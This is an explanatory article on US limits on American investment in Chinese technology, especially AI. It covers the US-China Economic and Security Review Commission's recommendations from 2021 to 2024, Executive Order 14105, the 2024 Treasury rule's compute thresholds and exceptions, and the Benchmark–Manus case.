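# The US-China Economic and Security Review Commission and limits on US investment in Chinese AI

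## The Commission and its first proposals to screen investment in China

The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission is a bipartisan advisory body that Congress created in October 2000. It studies how trade and investment between the United States and China affect American national security, and each year it recommends action to Congress. Since at least 2021, it has urged limits on outbound investment, meaning investment by Americans in companies or projects abroad. The US government has since restricted some of that investment, including some in artificial intelligence.

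The Commission has twelve members, who serve terms of about two years. According to the Commission's *Fact Sheet*, the majority and minority leaders of the Senate, the Speaker of the House and the House minority leader pick three each, so neither party can fill it alone. The Commission's *Charter*, the text of its founding statute, requires a report by 1 December every year. The report must cover, among many other topics, the movement of American production and research facilities to China and the security implications of US investment there. The Commission may hold hearings and request information from the Defense Department and the Central Intelligence Agency, but it can only recommend action to Congress or the president, and neither has to follow its recommendations.

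### Why money sent abroad became a security question

American law already provided for inbound investment review and export controls. The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS), a group of government departments chaired by the Treasury, reviews foreign investments in the country for security risks. Export controls, which the Commerce Department runs for most civilian technology, govern which goods, software and technical knowledge may leave the country. Neither system applies much when an American venture capital fund buys a stake in a Beijing start-up, because no foreigner acquires anything in the United States and, as long as the fund's partners hand over no controlled technology, nothing that needs an export licence leaves the country.

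*U.S.-China Financial Connectivity and Risks to U.S. National Security*, a chapter of the Commission's 2021 annual report, argued that American investors' technical and financial expertise and business contacts may be worth more to Chinese technology firms than their capital. The capital alone might not matter much, since Chinese start-ups can also raise money from the state and from domestic investors. Adam Lysenko of Strider Technologies had told the Commission that foreign private equity investors often lend their in-house technical experts to the Chinese companies they own, which speeds up product development. The Commission also thought that the arrival of well-known foreign wealth managers made China's financial markets look more sophisticated and stable than they were, and so drew in other investors.

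### What Congress dropped in 2018

Congress had accepted a similar argument three years earlier about foreign investment in the United States. The Foreign Investment Risk Review Modernization Act of 2018 extended CFIUS review to certain minority stakes in American companies, on the theory that an investor without control can still learn a lot from a board seat or from unpublished technical information. The version that its author, Senator John Cornyn of Texas, introduced in November 2017 went further. It also gave CFIUS power over some joint ventures abroad in which an American company shared both intellectual property and know-how in a critical technology with a foreign partner. Cornyn feared that a Chinese company could obtain through a joint venture in China what CFIUS would have stopped it from buying in America.

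David Hanke, who helped draft the bill as a member of Cornyn's staff, said in his *Testimony before the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission* (2021) that technology and manufacturing companies with large operations in China fought the provision until its sponsors gave it up. His role means he is not a neutral source, but the Congressional Research Service gives much the same account. Its *Regulation of U.S. Outbound Investment to China* (2026) attributes the loss or dilution of the outbound provisions to business pressure "and other policy considerations".

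Outbound deals stayed under export controls instead, according to the American Action Forum's *Congress Passes Ambitious CFIUS Reform*. A companion law required the Commerce Department to identify and control "emerging and foundational technologies" that are essential to national security. Foundational technologies were mature ones, such as older generations of semiconductors, that the department had stopped controlling but Chinese partners were still acquiring through joint ventures. Hanke testified that by September 2021 the department had not imposed controls on any foundational technology.

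The department's answer came from Jeremy Pelter, then its acting under secretary for industry and security. He told the Commission that if the United States acts alone and foreign suppliers sell comparable items, China still gets the technology, while American companies lose the revenue that pays for their research. Limits on investment face the same problem, because a start-up that loses its American backer can look for another investor.

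### Earlier bans on military companies' shares

By 2021 the government had restricted one kind of outbound investment, the purchase of shares and bonds in certain listed companies. In November 2020 President Trump barred Americans from trading the securities of 31 companies that the Defense Department had designated as Chinese military companies. President Biden's order of June 2021 superseded Trump's (Congressional Research Service, 2021). Biden's order raised the number of companies to 59, put the Treasury in charge of the list and extended the ban to makers of surveillance technology.

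The Commission found several weaknesses in these bans. They rested on emergency powers, which are temporary. The smartphone maker Xiaomi and the data firm Luokung won preliminary injunctions in 2021 after a federal court found insufficient evidence of their military ties. When American holders sold, Asian and European investors bought some of the shares at a discount. The bans also applied only to publicly traded securities, so an American fund could still finance private start-ups, where the Commission thought the risk might be higher.

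### The 2021 recommendations

The Commission's 11 sitting members unanimously approved its *2021 Report to Congress*, which appeared in November of that year. The report contained 32 recommendations, and the Commission singled out ten as the most important. In the fourth of these, it asked Congress to consider legislation creating the authority to "screen the offshoring of critical supply chains and production capabilities" to China. It added that this "would include screening related outbound investment by U.S. entities."

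Under the proposed law, the secretaries of defense and commerce and the US Trade Representative would write procedures for evaluating new and existing supply relationships with China. They would look for harm to critical American interests, including the loss of domestic production capacity. The president could then prohibit a supply relationship or a particular transaction.

Brett Fortnam's *U.S.-China Commission* (2021), a report in the trade newsletter Inside Trade, described this as an outbound investment review mechanism for critical parts of the supply chain. That description is fair, but the limit to supply chains is important. Officials would screen moves of production out of the United States, and would review investment only where it related to such a move. A venture fund's stake in a Chinese software start-up would fit awkwardly at best if no American factory closed and no American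 supplier moved as a result. The Commission named no technologies and left it to Congress to define which supply chains were critical.

Other recommendations dealt with American holdings of Chinese securities, and here the Commission was a good deal more specific:

- Congress should consider banning new investment in variable interest entities linked to Chinese companies. These are structures that give foreign shareholders a contractual claim on a Chinese business in place of ownership, and the Commission described them as illegal under Chinese law. Failing a ban, it wanted warning labels, marked stock symbols and an end to favourable tax treatment.
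- The ban on military companies' securities should also stop Americans from executing or servicing such trades for foreigners.
- A Chinese company sanctioned under one US authority should automatically face sanctions under the others, unless the president or the original authority granted a waiver.
- The Treasury should publish yearly figures on American portfolio investment in China, including money that passes through offshore centres such as the Cayman Islands.

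One reason for the proposals was the amount of money involved. The Commission cited estimates by the research firm Rhodium Group that American holdings of Chinese shares and bonds had grown from $765 billion in 2017 to as much as $1.2 trillion at the end of 2020. Much of this growth was nearly automatic, because funds that copy a stock index have to buy Chinese shares when the index's compiler adds them. Index compilers do not consider national security. Two Chinese technology firms, iFlytek and Dahua, were still in a leading index of Chinese shares in September 2021, almost two years after the Commerce Department had restricted exports to them over surveillance in Xinjiang.

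The Commission conceded that it was "not clear" whether Beijing was actively diverting foreign capital towards national objectives. It argued more generally that the Chinese state had arranged its capital markets to fund its priorities and was enlisting civilian firms in military work under a policy known as military-civil fusion. American investors therefore could not always know what their money would support.

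In 2020 American investors took part in funding rounds worth $20 billion, or 29 percent of all the venture capital that Chinese start-ups raised. An Atlantic Council article gives a similar share, about a third by value, for recent years. Both figures count the full value of deals that included an American investor. The investor's own contribution seldom becomes public, so the total American share was smaller by an unknown amount.

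The Commission considered venture capital and private equity potentially more dangerous than share purchases because investors provide expertise along with money, but none of the recommendations in its finance chapter would have created a review of venture deals. One proposed full blocking sanctions on certain categories of Chinese companies, which would have stopped all dealings with them, including private investment. For other Chinese companies, the closest any recommendation came to reviewing venture deals was the fourth's brief reference to "related" investment.

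### How far AI figured

None of the Commission's ten main recommendations in 2021 mentions artificial intelligence, but the finance chapter discusses AI companies, mostly as examples of where American money had gone. The clearest example is SenseTime, a Chinese computer vision company that raised $620 million in May 2018 from a group that included the investment arm of the American chip designer Qualcomm. In October 2019 the Commerce Department restricted exports to SenseTime by adding it to the Entity List because of the company's role in human rights violations against Uyghur Muslims. The chapter also discusses Megvii and CloudWalk, two other Chinese facial recognition companies.

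In 2021, a year before ChatGPT made general-purpose language models famous, the AI that worried the Commission was largely surveillance technology. The Commission had some reason to pay attention to AI. It found that foreign venture investors in China had mostly preferred online shopping and consumer services, but that speech recognition and computer vision were among the few advanced fields that attracted them. Still, it proposed no definition of an AI company and no test for deciding which AI systems Americans should not finance.

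### The response from business

American companies in China were unenthusiastic. In the South China Morning Post, Amanda Lee quoted Kerr Gibbs, president of the American Chamber of Commerce in Shanghai, who questioned what the Commission was expecting. Besides the screening of existing supply relationships, the Commission wanted publicly traded American companies with facilities in China to report every year on any Communist Party committees in their operations there and on the corporate decisions those committees had taken part in.

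Large asset managers were moving toward more investment in China. Analysts at BlackRock had advised clients to raise their allocations to Chinese assets by as much as three times, citing long-term returns and diversification. Teresa Kong, a portfolio manager at Matthews Asia, told the Commission that the unclear wording of the first securities ban had led some brokers to stop quoting prices, which left investors with paper losses. The Commission acknowledged that other countries' investors could readily replace American money and that restrictions might work better if allies joined in, but its fourth recommendation makes no provision for allies.

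### The National Critical Capabilities Defense bill

In May 2021, six months before the Commission reported, Senators Bob Casey and John Cornyn and four colleagues from both parties introduced a bill, *To require reviews of United States investment in foreign countries* (2021), covering investment that might threaten "national critical capabilities". Hanke told the Commission in September that the bill would be an appropriate reform "with certain improvements". The national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, had said in July that the administration was also looking at outbound investment that could get around the spirit of export controls.

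The House version, the *National Critical Capabilities Defense Act of 2021* (2021), followed in December. It proposed reviewing deals case by case. An American business had to notify a new committee if it planned to move production, development or other essential work on a critical capability to a "country of concern", or to transfer it to a company tied to one. The committee, made up of twelve departments and agencies and led by the US Trade Representative, had 60 days to review the deal and recommend action. It could also open a review itself, and had to do so if the chair and the senior minority member of a relevant congressional committee jointly asked. The president then had 15 days to announce a decision. He could block the deal only if there was credible evidence of an unacceptable risk and other laws gave him no adequate way to deal with it.

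The bill clearly resembled the Commission's fourth recommendation. Both started from supply chains and treated investment as one way a country loses them. Both involved the Trade Representative and the secretaries of defense and commerce, and both left the final decision to the president. The Commission's version covered existing supply relationships, while the bill covered only proposed or pending transactions. The bill applied to more countries and added a duty to notify, deadlines and a standard of evidence.

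Its definition of critical capabilities reflects the pandemic, listing medicines and protective equipment first, then goods for critical infrastructure and components for weapons systems. The definition does not mention AI, although the committee could add further goods, services and supply chains by regulation.

The Senate bill never came to a vote. The bill tracker LegiScan lists a Banking Committee hearing in September 2022 as its last action. House members revived the idea in the *National Critical Capabilities Defense Act of 2023* (2023), which required notification and review of investments that might threaten "the national security of the United States", a broader phrase than the earlier title used. The Congressional Research Service reported that some people called this approach a "reverse CFIUS".

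### After 2021

In 2022 the Commission made 39 recommendations, and supply chains were again prominent. The Alliance for American Manufacturing's *U.S.-China Commission Unveils Recommendations for Addressing the Economic and Security Challenges* lists among the ten most important a proposal for a new executive-branch office to monitor the country's most critical supply chains, and one on revoking China's permanent normal trade relations, the status that entitles its goods to ordinary tariffs. The proposals followed from the Commission's conclusion that years of trying to talk China out of its trade practices had failed and that the United States should build up its own resilience instead, according to the law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Decoupling, Divestment, Revoking MFN Among Recommendations in New China Report*.

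A monitoring office of this kind would gather information about dependence on China, but would not by itself give anyone the power to stop an investment. President Biden provided that power in August 2023, before the Commission's report for that year was due, by ordering the Treasury to restrict certain investments in three Chinese technology sectors, including AI, without case-by-case review.

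## The 2023 executive order and the 2024 Treasury rule on AI investment

Executive Order 14105, which President Biden signed on 9 August 2023, directed the Treasury to write regulations banning some American investments in sensitive Chinese technology and requiring investors to report others. The order did not stop any investment by itself. The Treasury issued the resulting regulation, the 2024 rule, on 28 October 2024, according to the White House's *Addressing U.S. Investments in Certain National Security Technologies and Products* (2024). The rule took effect on 2 January 2025.

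### The executive order

*Addressing United States Investments in Certain National Security Technologies and Products* (Biden, 2023) relied mainly on the International Emergency Economic Powers Act. This law lets a president regulate transactions in which foreigners have an interest once he has declared a national emergency over an unusual threat from abroad, as Biden did. Like the earlier bans on Chinese military companies' shares, the new program was easy to undo because the president has to renew the emergency every year, and a successor can let it lapse.

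Biden warned that some countries were removing the barriers between civilian and military industry and could exploit American investment to develop military technology. Like the Commission in 2021, he was also concerned about what the order calls the "intangible benefits" that American investors can bring besides their money: prestige, management help, contacts with skilled people, access to markets and further financing.

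The order covers three sectors: semiconductors and microelectronics, quantum information technologies, and artificial intelligence. Biden chose them because advances in computing could lead to better weapons and codebreaking. An annex names China, together with Hong Kong and Macau, as the only country of concern. The Commission's 2021 proposal had started from supply chains instead.

The order also differs from the National Critical Capabilities Defense bills, under which a committee would have reviewed deals one at a time. Biden told the Treasury to define two categories of deals in advance. Investors must notify the Treasury of deals that may contribute to the threat, and deals that pose a "particularly acute" threat are prohibited. Investors have to work out for themselves which category a deal falls into. The Congressional Research Service lists the absence of case-by-case review as a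 difference from CFIUS.

One commenter asked the U.S. Department of the Treasury to license AI deals if the parties could show that the technology would not reach military, intelligence or surveillance users. The Treasury explained its refusal in the preamble to its rule, *Provisions Pertaining to U.S. Investments in Certain National Security Technologies and Products* (2024). It argued that reviewing each transaction would take a lot of time and staff and would probably not produce the approvals the commenter expected, because such AI systems can have both civilian and military uses. Officials do review individual deals when an investor requests an exemption on the ground that the deal is in the national interest.

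Another commenter questioned the legal basis, arguing that the emergency law does not allow the president to restrict most exports of information and that a rule aimed at expertise and professional contacts restricts them. The Treasury replied that it was regulating transactions, and that giving a Chinese company access to expertise or a network is not in itself a covered transaction. The rule therefore affects the expertise that worried both Biden and the Commission only when it comes with an investment.

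### Who and what the rule covers

AGORA, an online archive of AI laws and policies, has the full text of the rule under the title *Outbound Investment Security Rule (U.S. Treasury)* (2024). The rule defines a US person as any American citizen or permanent resident, any company or fund organised under American law, including its foreign branches, and anyone in the United States. A US person that controls a foreign company must report its notifiable deals and take all reasonable steps to prevent prohibited ones. An American executive at a foreign fund may not knowingly direct a deal that would be prohibited for a US person, but can step aside and leave the decision to colleagues.

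The other party has to be a covered foreign person. Usually this is a Chinese person or company that carries out one of the activities listed in the rule, such as developing certain AI systems. A company counts as Chinese if it meets any one of several tests:

- It has its headquarters or principal place of business in China, or is organised under Chinese law.
- The Chinese government controls it.
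- Chinese citizens, companies or government bodies together hold at least half of its equity, its votes or the voting power of its board.

The ownership test applies to companies anywhere in the world. A start-up in California can count as Chinese if its majority owner is a Chinese citizen without US permanent residence.

A holding company can be a covered foreign person without developing anything itself. It qualifies if it has a stake in, a board seat at or contractual control over Chinese companies that do the listed work, and those companies account for more than half of its revenue, net income, capital spending or operating expenses. Including contractual control extends the rule to variable interest entities, the structures in which the Commission had suggested banning new investment.

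The rule covers purchases of shares, debt that can convert into shares, and loans that give the lender a share of the profits or a seat on the board. It also covers joint ventures, wherever they are, and new operations in China that will do the listed work. It can also cover investing in a foreign fund as a limited partner, who supplies money but does not run the fund, if the investor knows that the fund will probably buy into Chinese companies in the three sectors. If the fund is American, the fund itself has to comply.

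The Treasury did not mean to cover ordinary bank lending, research collaborations between universities or licences for intellectual property. Technology can therefore still move to China by contract, subject to export controls.

### What investors must find out and report

An investor breaks the rule only if it knew the relevant facts, but the Treasury defines knowledge broadly. The definition includes awareness that a fact is highly probable, and anything the investor would have learned through a "reasonable and diligent inquiry". Officials assess an inquiry by looking at the questions the investor asked, the contractual assurances it sought, the public and commercial databases it checked and any warning signs, such as evasive answers. They also consider whether the investor deliberately avoided learning the facts.

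Several investors asked for a safe harbour, a fixed set of steps that would protect them from penalties, and others asked for a list of covered Chinese companies. The Treasury rejected both requests. It argued that a list would miss young start-ups and soon be out of date, and that companies could restructure to stay off it. It also thought that investors in early-stage companies usually have better information than the government does. That is probably true of a fund that has spent weeks with a start-up's founders, but one commenter pointed out that only the Chinese company would have much of the information, so investors would have to rely on answers they could not verify.

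The US person must file a notice within 30 days after a notifiable deal is completed. The notice describes the parties, the value of the deal, the commercial reason for it and the known users of the technology. The Treasury may ask questions or send only an electronic receipt. An investor that learns only afterwards that a deal was notifiable or prohibited must report it within 30 days of finding out.

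Civil penalties can reach $250,000, adjusted for inflation, or twice the value of the transaction, whichever is greater. Wilful violations are crimes punishable by up to 20 years in prison. The Treasury can also force an investor to sell what it bought in a prohibited deal.

### The AI provisions

The rule defines an AI system broadly, as a machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions for objectives set by people. The definition also covers any software, hardware or tool that runs even partly on such a system. Whether an investment falls under the rule depends on what the system is for, how much compute was used to train it and whether the company is on a government list.

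| Test | Prohibited | Notifiable |
|---|---|---|
| Military, government intelligence or mass surveillance use | The system's design is exclusively for such a use, or the company intends such a use | The system's design is for such a use, but neither condition for a ban applies |
| Cybersecurity, digital forensics, penetration testing or control of robots | No ban on this ground alone | The company intends such a use |
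| Training compute, AI systems in general | More than 10²⁵ operations | More than 10²³ and up to 10²⁵ operations |
| Training compute, mainly biological sequence data | More than 10²⁴ operations | More than 10²³ and up to 10²⁴ operations |
| Company on certain US government lists | Any AI system that would otherwise make the deal notifiable | Does not apply |

Military uses include weapons targeting, target identification, combat simulation, control of vehicles and weapons, military decision-making, logistics, and the design of weapons, including chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear ones. The rule also gives examples of features that may serve intelligence or mass surveillance, such as image recognition, location tracking, hidden listening devices, and the mining of text, audio or video. Commenters feared that any commercial product with image recognition would qualify, so the Treasury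 clarified the wording to show that these features are only examples.

Investors also complained that they could not easily tell a system designed for military use from one designed only for that use. The Treasury suggested looking at the developer's funding, customers, training data and test results. It added that the compute thresholds would sometimes make this distinction unnecessary.

Those thresholds apply regardless of a system's purpose, so they can cover an ordinary chatbot. The Treasury said it did not want to cover AI with purely civilian uses and no potential consequences for national security, but it evidently considered a large enough model a potential risk in itself. It refused exceptions for health care, education and agriculture, and for medical and automotive robots.

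The Treasury set the threshold for requiring notice at 10²³ operations of training compute after looking at how many publicly known Chinese models would be affected. It had considered 10²⁴, 10²⁵ and 10²⁶ for the general ban. Several commenters wanted 10²⁶, to match Biden's October 2023 order on AI safety, and one said that some widely available commercial models had already used 10²⁵. The Treasury chose 10²⁵, which it said would cover a number of Chinese models with implications for national security. Commenters also disagreed about the lower threshold for biological data, and one of them thought the link between training compute and biological risk was too uncertain to justify a ban.

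Developers cannot stay under a compute threshold by splitting training across several models. A company that combines smaller models must count the compute used to train each one and to combine them. If it trains one model on knowledge transferred from another, it must count the compute used to train both.

The Treasury said the thresholds would probably need to change as AI developed, and the rule requires periodic reviews. The 2026 proposed rule would drop the thresholds.

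### Exceptions

The main exceptions are:

- publicly traded securities, on any exchange in the world or over the counter
- shares in funds registered with the US securities regulator, such as index funds, mutual funds and exchange-traded funds
- limited partner stakes in other funds, if the investor commits no more than $2 million or has a binding promise that its money will not go into restricted deals
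- derivatives that give no right to acquire shares or assets of a covered foreign person
- purchases of everything that Chinese owners hold in a company, if it is no longer a covered foreign person afterwards
- some dealings between an American parent and a foreign company it already controls, and payments under commitments that were binding before the rule took effect
- shares and options that employees receive as pay

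The first four do not apply if the investor gets rights beyond the standard protections for minority shareholders.

The Treasury kept the rule narrow because it wanted to cover investments likely to convey "both capital and intangible benefits" without disturbing the wider economy. Someone who buys an index fund gives no management advice to the companies in it. By the same reasoning, the Treasury refused a general exception for small deals, since a small investment from a well-known backer can help a young company find other investors and contacts.

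One commenter called the rule's treatment of index funds a "passive-index loophole". The Treasury answered that it had deliberately excluded investments unlikely to transfer intangible benefits. This is consistent with its view that the harm comes from those benefits, but it will not satisfy anyone who thinks the money itself is the problem. The Commission wanted wider coverage.

### A worked example

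Suppose an American venture fund wants to buy 10 percent of a private chatbot company in Shanghai, and training the company's model took 3×10²⁴ operations. The fund is a US person, and a purchase of shares is a covered type of deal. The company is a covered foreign person because it has its headquarters in China and develops an AI system above the 10²³ threshold. Its model used less than a third of the compute that would trigger a ban. If the chatbot has no military, intelligence or surveillance purpose and the company is not on any of the government lists, the deal is notifiable, which means the fund may go ahead without permission but must file a notice within 30 days after completion.

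The fund could not invest at all if the company were on the Entity List, the export control list to which the Commerce Department added SenseTime in 2019. The deal would also be prohibited if the company had trained its chatbot on knowledge transferred from a second model that took 8×10²⁴ operations to train, because the combined total would be 1.1×10²⁵.

Now suppose the chatbot's own training took 2×10²⁵ operations. This is twice the limit, so the deal is prohibited unless the Treasury grants a national interest exemption. A smaller stake would also be prohibited, because the rule sets no minimum size for direct purchases of private shares.

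Finally, if the company is listed in Hong Kong and the fund buys its 10 percent on the stock exchange, the purchase is an excepted transaction, even if the company's model was trained with 2×10²⁵ operations. The fund does not have to file a notice. The exception applies only if the shares are already trading and the fund receives no special rights, such as a board seat. An American bank that buys shares before a listing in order to resell them is therefore making a covered investment. The separate ban on the securities of certain Chinese military and surveillance companies still applies to purchases on the exchange.

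### Complaints about unclear terms

Three days after the Treasury issued the rule, the US-China Business Council, a trade group of more than 270 American companies that do business in China, asked for more guidance. In *USCBC Urges Treasury Department to Provide Further Guidance* (2024), it sought clarification of the knowledge standard, the definition of "joint venture" and the procedures for notices. Craig Allen, the council's president, said that many questions "remain inadequately addressed" and might harm multinational companies' business. The council supported the aim of protecting national security but thought the rule imposed "undue impediments" on American companies.

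The council's members have an interest in lighter rules, but the complaint has some substance. The rule's definitions omit "joint venture", although joining one can be a prohibited transaction. The Treasury's main answer on the knowledge standard was that it would consider all the facts and circumstances, which gives an investor little certainty before signing a deal. According to the Congressional Research Service, some business groups supported the program's tailored approach but worried that foreign companies would take any business that Americans lost in China.

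### Benchmark and Manus

An early test of the rule involved Manus, a start-up with Chinese origins that makes an AI agent, a program that does tasks such as research and building websites. In spring 2025 the Silicon Valley venture firm Benchmark Capital led a $75 million investment in Manus. Semafor's *US Treasury examining Benchmark Capital's ties to Chinese startup Manus AI* (2025) reported that the Treasury had since asked Benchmark whether the new restrictions covered the deal. Benchmark had not filed a notice, because several American law firms had advised it that the rule did not apply.

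In their first argument, the lawyers pointed out that Manus's parent company, Butterfly Effect, was incorporated in the Cayman Islands, had employees in the United States, Singapore, Japan and China, and kept its data outside China on servers run by Western companies. These facts do not settle whether the company is Chinese under the rule. A Cayman company still counts as Chinese if its managers direct it mainly from China or if Chinese citizens own half of it, and the rule does not consider where it stores its data.

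Their second argument was that Manus was a "wrapper", a company that builds a product on other firms' models. It used models from Anthropic and Alibaba, among others, and fine-tuned some of them, which means it trained them further. The Treasury had said that a company does not become an AI developer just by using another firm's model, but does if it makes a "substantive modification", including one that advances or repurposes what the model can do. The rule exempts fine-tuning only for a company's own internal, non-commercial use, and Manus was making a product for others. The argument therefore depended on how much the fine-tuning had changed the models, which an outsider could hardly judge.

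The wrapper argument also exposed a weakness in using training compute as a measure. Semafor noted that recent progress in AI had come less from training and more from techniques that run a model repeatedly until it reaches a good answer. A company could use American money to improve these techniques without ever training a large model.

Other investors publicly criticised Benchmark. Josh Wolfe of Lux Capital wrote that the investment "makes zero sense", and Delian Asparouhov of Founders Fund said Benchmark's partners were assets to China, though not Chinese assets.

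Manus later moved its legal home to Singapore, but China still treated the company as a matter of its own national security and blocked Meta's proposed $2 billion purchase of it. Fu Fangjian, a finance professor at Singapore Management University, thinks the decision helped prompt new Chinese rules on outbound investment. Those rules apply from 1 July 2026, according to *Beijing clarifies outbound investment rules after Manus deal block* (Cheng, 2026).

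According to Rhodium Group's *Bessent Takes a Big Swing with Outbound Investment Controls*, the move to Singapore made it hard for the US Treasury to justify its review. Rhodium thinks the 2026 proposed rule broadens the definition of "principal place of business" to prevent a similar case.

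## The Commission's 2024 proposal for broader restrictions

In its *2024 Report to Congress*, published on 19 November 2024, the Commission asked Congress to create an Outbound Investment Office. The office would ban American investment in more Chinese technologies and collect information on much of the remaining investment. All twelve members voted for the report, which came out three weeks after the Treasury issued the 2024 rule. The Commission listed the office among the ten most important of its 32 recommendations. Those ten also include a "Manhattan Project-like program" to develop artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that matches or exceeds people in every kind of thinking.

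### The proposed office

The office would have its own staff and budget. According to the *Comprehensive List of the Commission's 2024 Recommendations* (2024), the office would prohibit investment "through a sector-based approach" in technologies that the United States has identified as a threat. It would add sectors over time to bring investment restrictions into line with export controls. Investors would have to notify the government of more of their legal investments than under the 2024 rule.

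| | 2024 rule | Commission's proposal |
|---|---|---|
| Who runs it | The Treasury's Office of Investment Security | A new office in the executive branch, department not specified |
| Legal basis | An executive order under emergency powers | An instruction from Congress |
| Reason for a ban | A threat to national security | A threat to national or economic security |
| Sectors | Semiconductors, quantum technologies and AI | A growing list, aligned with export controls |
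| Notifications | Certain deals in semiconductors and AI (covered quantum deals are all banned) | Sectors where investment is not prohibited |
| Passive investment | Mostly exempt | Notification now, with bans left for later debate |

The proposal's effect on AI companies depends largely on what "sector-based" means. The 2024 rule is already sector-based in one sense, because it restricts types of technology rather than using a list of banned companies. But within AI, it bans only deals that meet its tests of purpose, training compute or government listing. The Commission did not say whether its proposed office would keep such tests. If the office dropped them, the American fund in the earlier example could not buy a stake in the Shanghai chatbot company, whereas the 2024 rule only requires it to file a notice. Keeping them might change little for AI investors, and most of the expansion would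 affect other industries.

The link to export controls is easiest to understand for semiconductors. The Commission complained that the United States had tightened controls on chip technology but had only recently begun to consider restricting American investment in China's chip industry. The link is less clear for AI, because export controls apply to things that leave the United States, such as chips, software and technical knowledge, and not to models that Chinese companies train themselves. A list of controlled exports would therefore be of limited help in deciding which Chinese model developers Americans may finance.

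Matching investment bans to export controls might also leave out "legacy" chips, the older designs that American industry and the US military still need. These chips worried the Commission, which reported that export controls had pushed Chinese manufacturers towards them. If the controls encouraged that shift by concentrating on newer chips, investment bans with the same scope would have the same gap. The office could presumably still restrict investment in legacy chips as a threat to economic security, a ground that the 2024 rule lacks.

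The Commission was more cautious about passive investment. It wanted notifications of these flows to "help inform debates" about extending the bans to portfolio investment, but did not propose extending them itself. It also did not specify who would have to file the notifications. Many Americans own Chinese shares through a pension or index fund without knowing it, so the duty would probably have to fall on fund managers.

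### What the Commission was criticising

The recommendation was not a verdict on the Treasury's final rule, because the Commission's report was current only to 11 October 2024 and the Treasury issued the rule on 28 October. The timing makes this easy to miss, since the recommendation was published after the rule, as Export Compliance Daily's *Congressional Panel Calls for New Mechanisms to Bolster Export Controls on China* (2024) noted.

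The Commission could have commented on the draft rule, which the Treasury had released on 21 June, but did not mention it in the key findings of Chapter 6, on trade, export controls and investment. There, the Commission says that an outbound mechanism would curb transfers of management expertise, know-how and capital that current policy did not reach. It explicitly complains that the government had been slow, and describes the 2023 order as "yet-to-be-implemented".

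The recommendation implies that the order was too narrow, because the Commission asked for restrictions on more than the order's three sectors and for reports on passive investment flows, most of which the order exempted. But in its findings, the Commission did not criticise the order's choice of sectors, its treatment of AI or its exemptions, and it could not have assessed the final compute thresholds.

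Direct criticism of the final rule came from elsewhere. A week after the Commission's report, the conservative Heritage Foundation published Bryan Burack's *Congress Should Strengthen Treasury's Investment Restrictions for China* (2024), which objected that the rule left out portfolio investment and biotechnology and that its bans did not cover older generations of chips. Burack thought the rule would help counter China's military modernization, but he wanted to end American investment in China, which went well beyond the Commission's proposal.

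### The May 2024 hearing

The Commission heard testimony on the subject on 23 May 2024, a month before the draft rule appeared, so witnesses could discuss only the executive order and the Treasury's early outline of how it might carry out the order.

Commissioners Leland Miller and Michael Wessel led and opened the Commission's *Hearing on Key Economic Strategies for Leveling the U.S.-China Playing Field* (2024). Miller said that policymakers still disagreed about the scope, coverage and enforcement of export controls and investment restrictions. He asked which areas the government should prioritize and how it could coordinate with allies to make the measures effective and lasting. Wessel said that the administration's planned mechanism would fill a gap by preventing sectors denied American technology from benefiting from major American venture capital funds. The later proposal to align investment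 restrictions with export controls rests on the same idea.

Wessel also said that the Commission had recommended this mechanism in 2021. That somewhat overstates the earlier recommendation, which focused on supply chains.

#### Scissors: restrict sectors, and look at shares and bonds

Derek Scissors of the American Enterprise Institute, a conservative think tank, made the broadest case for restrictions. In *Funding Your Opponent's Technology Is Not Competing* (2024), he argued that American policy undermined itself. Washington subsidised chip production at home while American investors funded it in China, including by buying shares in state-backed companies. The government also stopped Chinese companies from buying certain technologies but let Americans fund the development of those technologies in China.

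Scissors opposed restrictions on individual companies. He argued that a private Chinese company cannot choose to be a safe partner because the state can direct its work, and that if the United States sanctions one company, the state can move the assets to another. The chairman of the Foreign Affairs Committee similarly argued at a U.S. House hearing that China's policy of military-civil fusion made country-wide bans on key technologies necessary. A list of companies does help investors, who can check a name far more easily than they can investigate a start-up's technology. Investors later asked the Treasury for such a list but did not get one.

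His plan was more gradual than his language suggested. It would start with four or five critical industries, and the list would be revised after two or three years. The first banned technologies could come from those already subject to export controls or CFIUS review, and he asked only that "at least some" of these be off limits. Chinese companies that repeatedly misrepresented themselves would go on the Treasury's main sanctions list. American investors who broke the rules would get a public warning and face criminal treatment if they ignored it.

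Scissors thought the regulations that eventually came from the executive order might be "better than nothing, barely", and preferred a more durable law. He also questioned whether the Treasury should run the program, and mentioned the Commerce and Defense departments as alternatives. He argued that if the program excluded portfolio investment, the Treasury's main qualification to run it was its experience with CFIUS, so the program should work like CFIUS.

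#### Kilcrease and Bauerle Danzman: restrict what investors teach

Former government official Emily Kilcrease, of the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, wanted targeted limits. Her testimony, *Outbound Investment Controls in a U.S. Economic Security Strategy* (2024), treats the transfer of know-how as the problem and opposes general controls on capital. She would focus the limits on chips, AI and military capability, align them with partner countries' rules, and have an independent party evaluate the results.

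Sarah Bauerle Danzman, a political economist at Indiana University, reached a similar position in her *Statement for the Record before the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission* (2024). She would restrict investments in a narrow set of sectors, based on whether the investor brings intangible benefits. Under that test, there would be a clear case for restricting investment by a venture firm that helps a Chinese AI start-up recruit engineers, but not by a pension fund that holds a few of the company's shares after it lists.

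The disagreement is mostly about whether the harm comes only from the expertise investors provide or also from their money. If only expertise does harm, the rules can exempt stock purchases and should focus on the few technologies where foreign help makes a difference. Exempting stock purchases, the largest flow of investment, makes little sense if money does harm as well. The 2024 rule follows Kilcrease and Bauerle Danzman fairly closely. The Commission is closer to Scissors in recommending a growing list of sectors, linking the restrictions to export controls and paying attention to passive investment, but it leaves his most contentious idea, limits on share purchases, for later.

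### Ending tax advantages

Another of the ten main recommendations is that Congress end federal tax advantages for investment in Chinese companies on any of three government lists: the Commerce Department's Entity List, the Treasury's list of companies in China's military-industrial complex, and the Defense Department's list of Chinese military companies. This would make those investments less profitable without banning them. Investors would lose the lower tax rate on capital gains and the right to carry capital losses forward to later years. Fund managers would lose the favourable tax treatment of carried interest, their share of a fund's profits. The change would not apply retroactively.

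The proposal would have covered AI companies on the Entity List, such as SenseTime. It would also have covered shares bought on a stock exchange, which the 2024 rule exempts. It would have had less effect on companies on the Treasury's list, because Americans were already barred from buying their securities. It would not have affected a young AI company that was on none of the lists.

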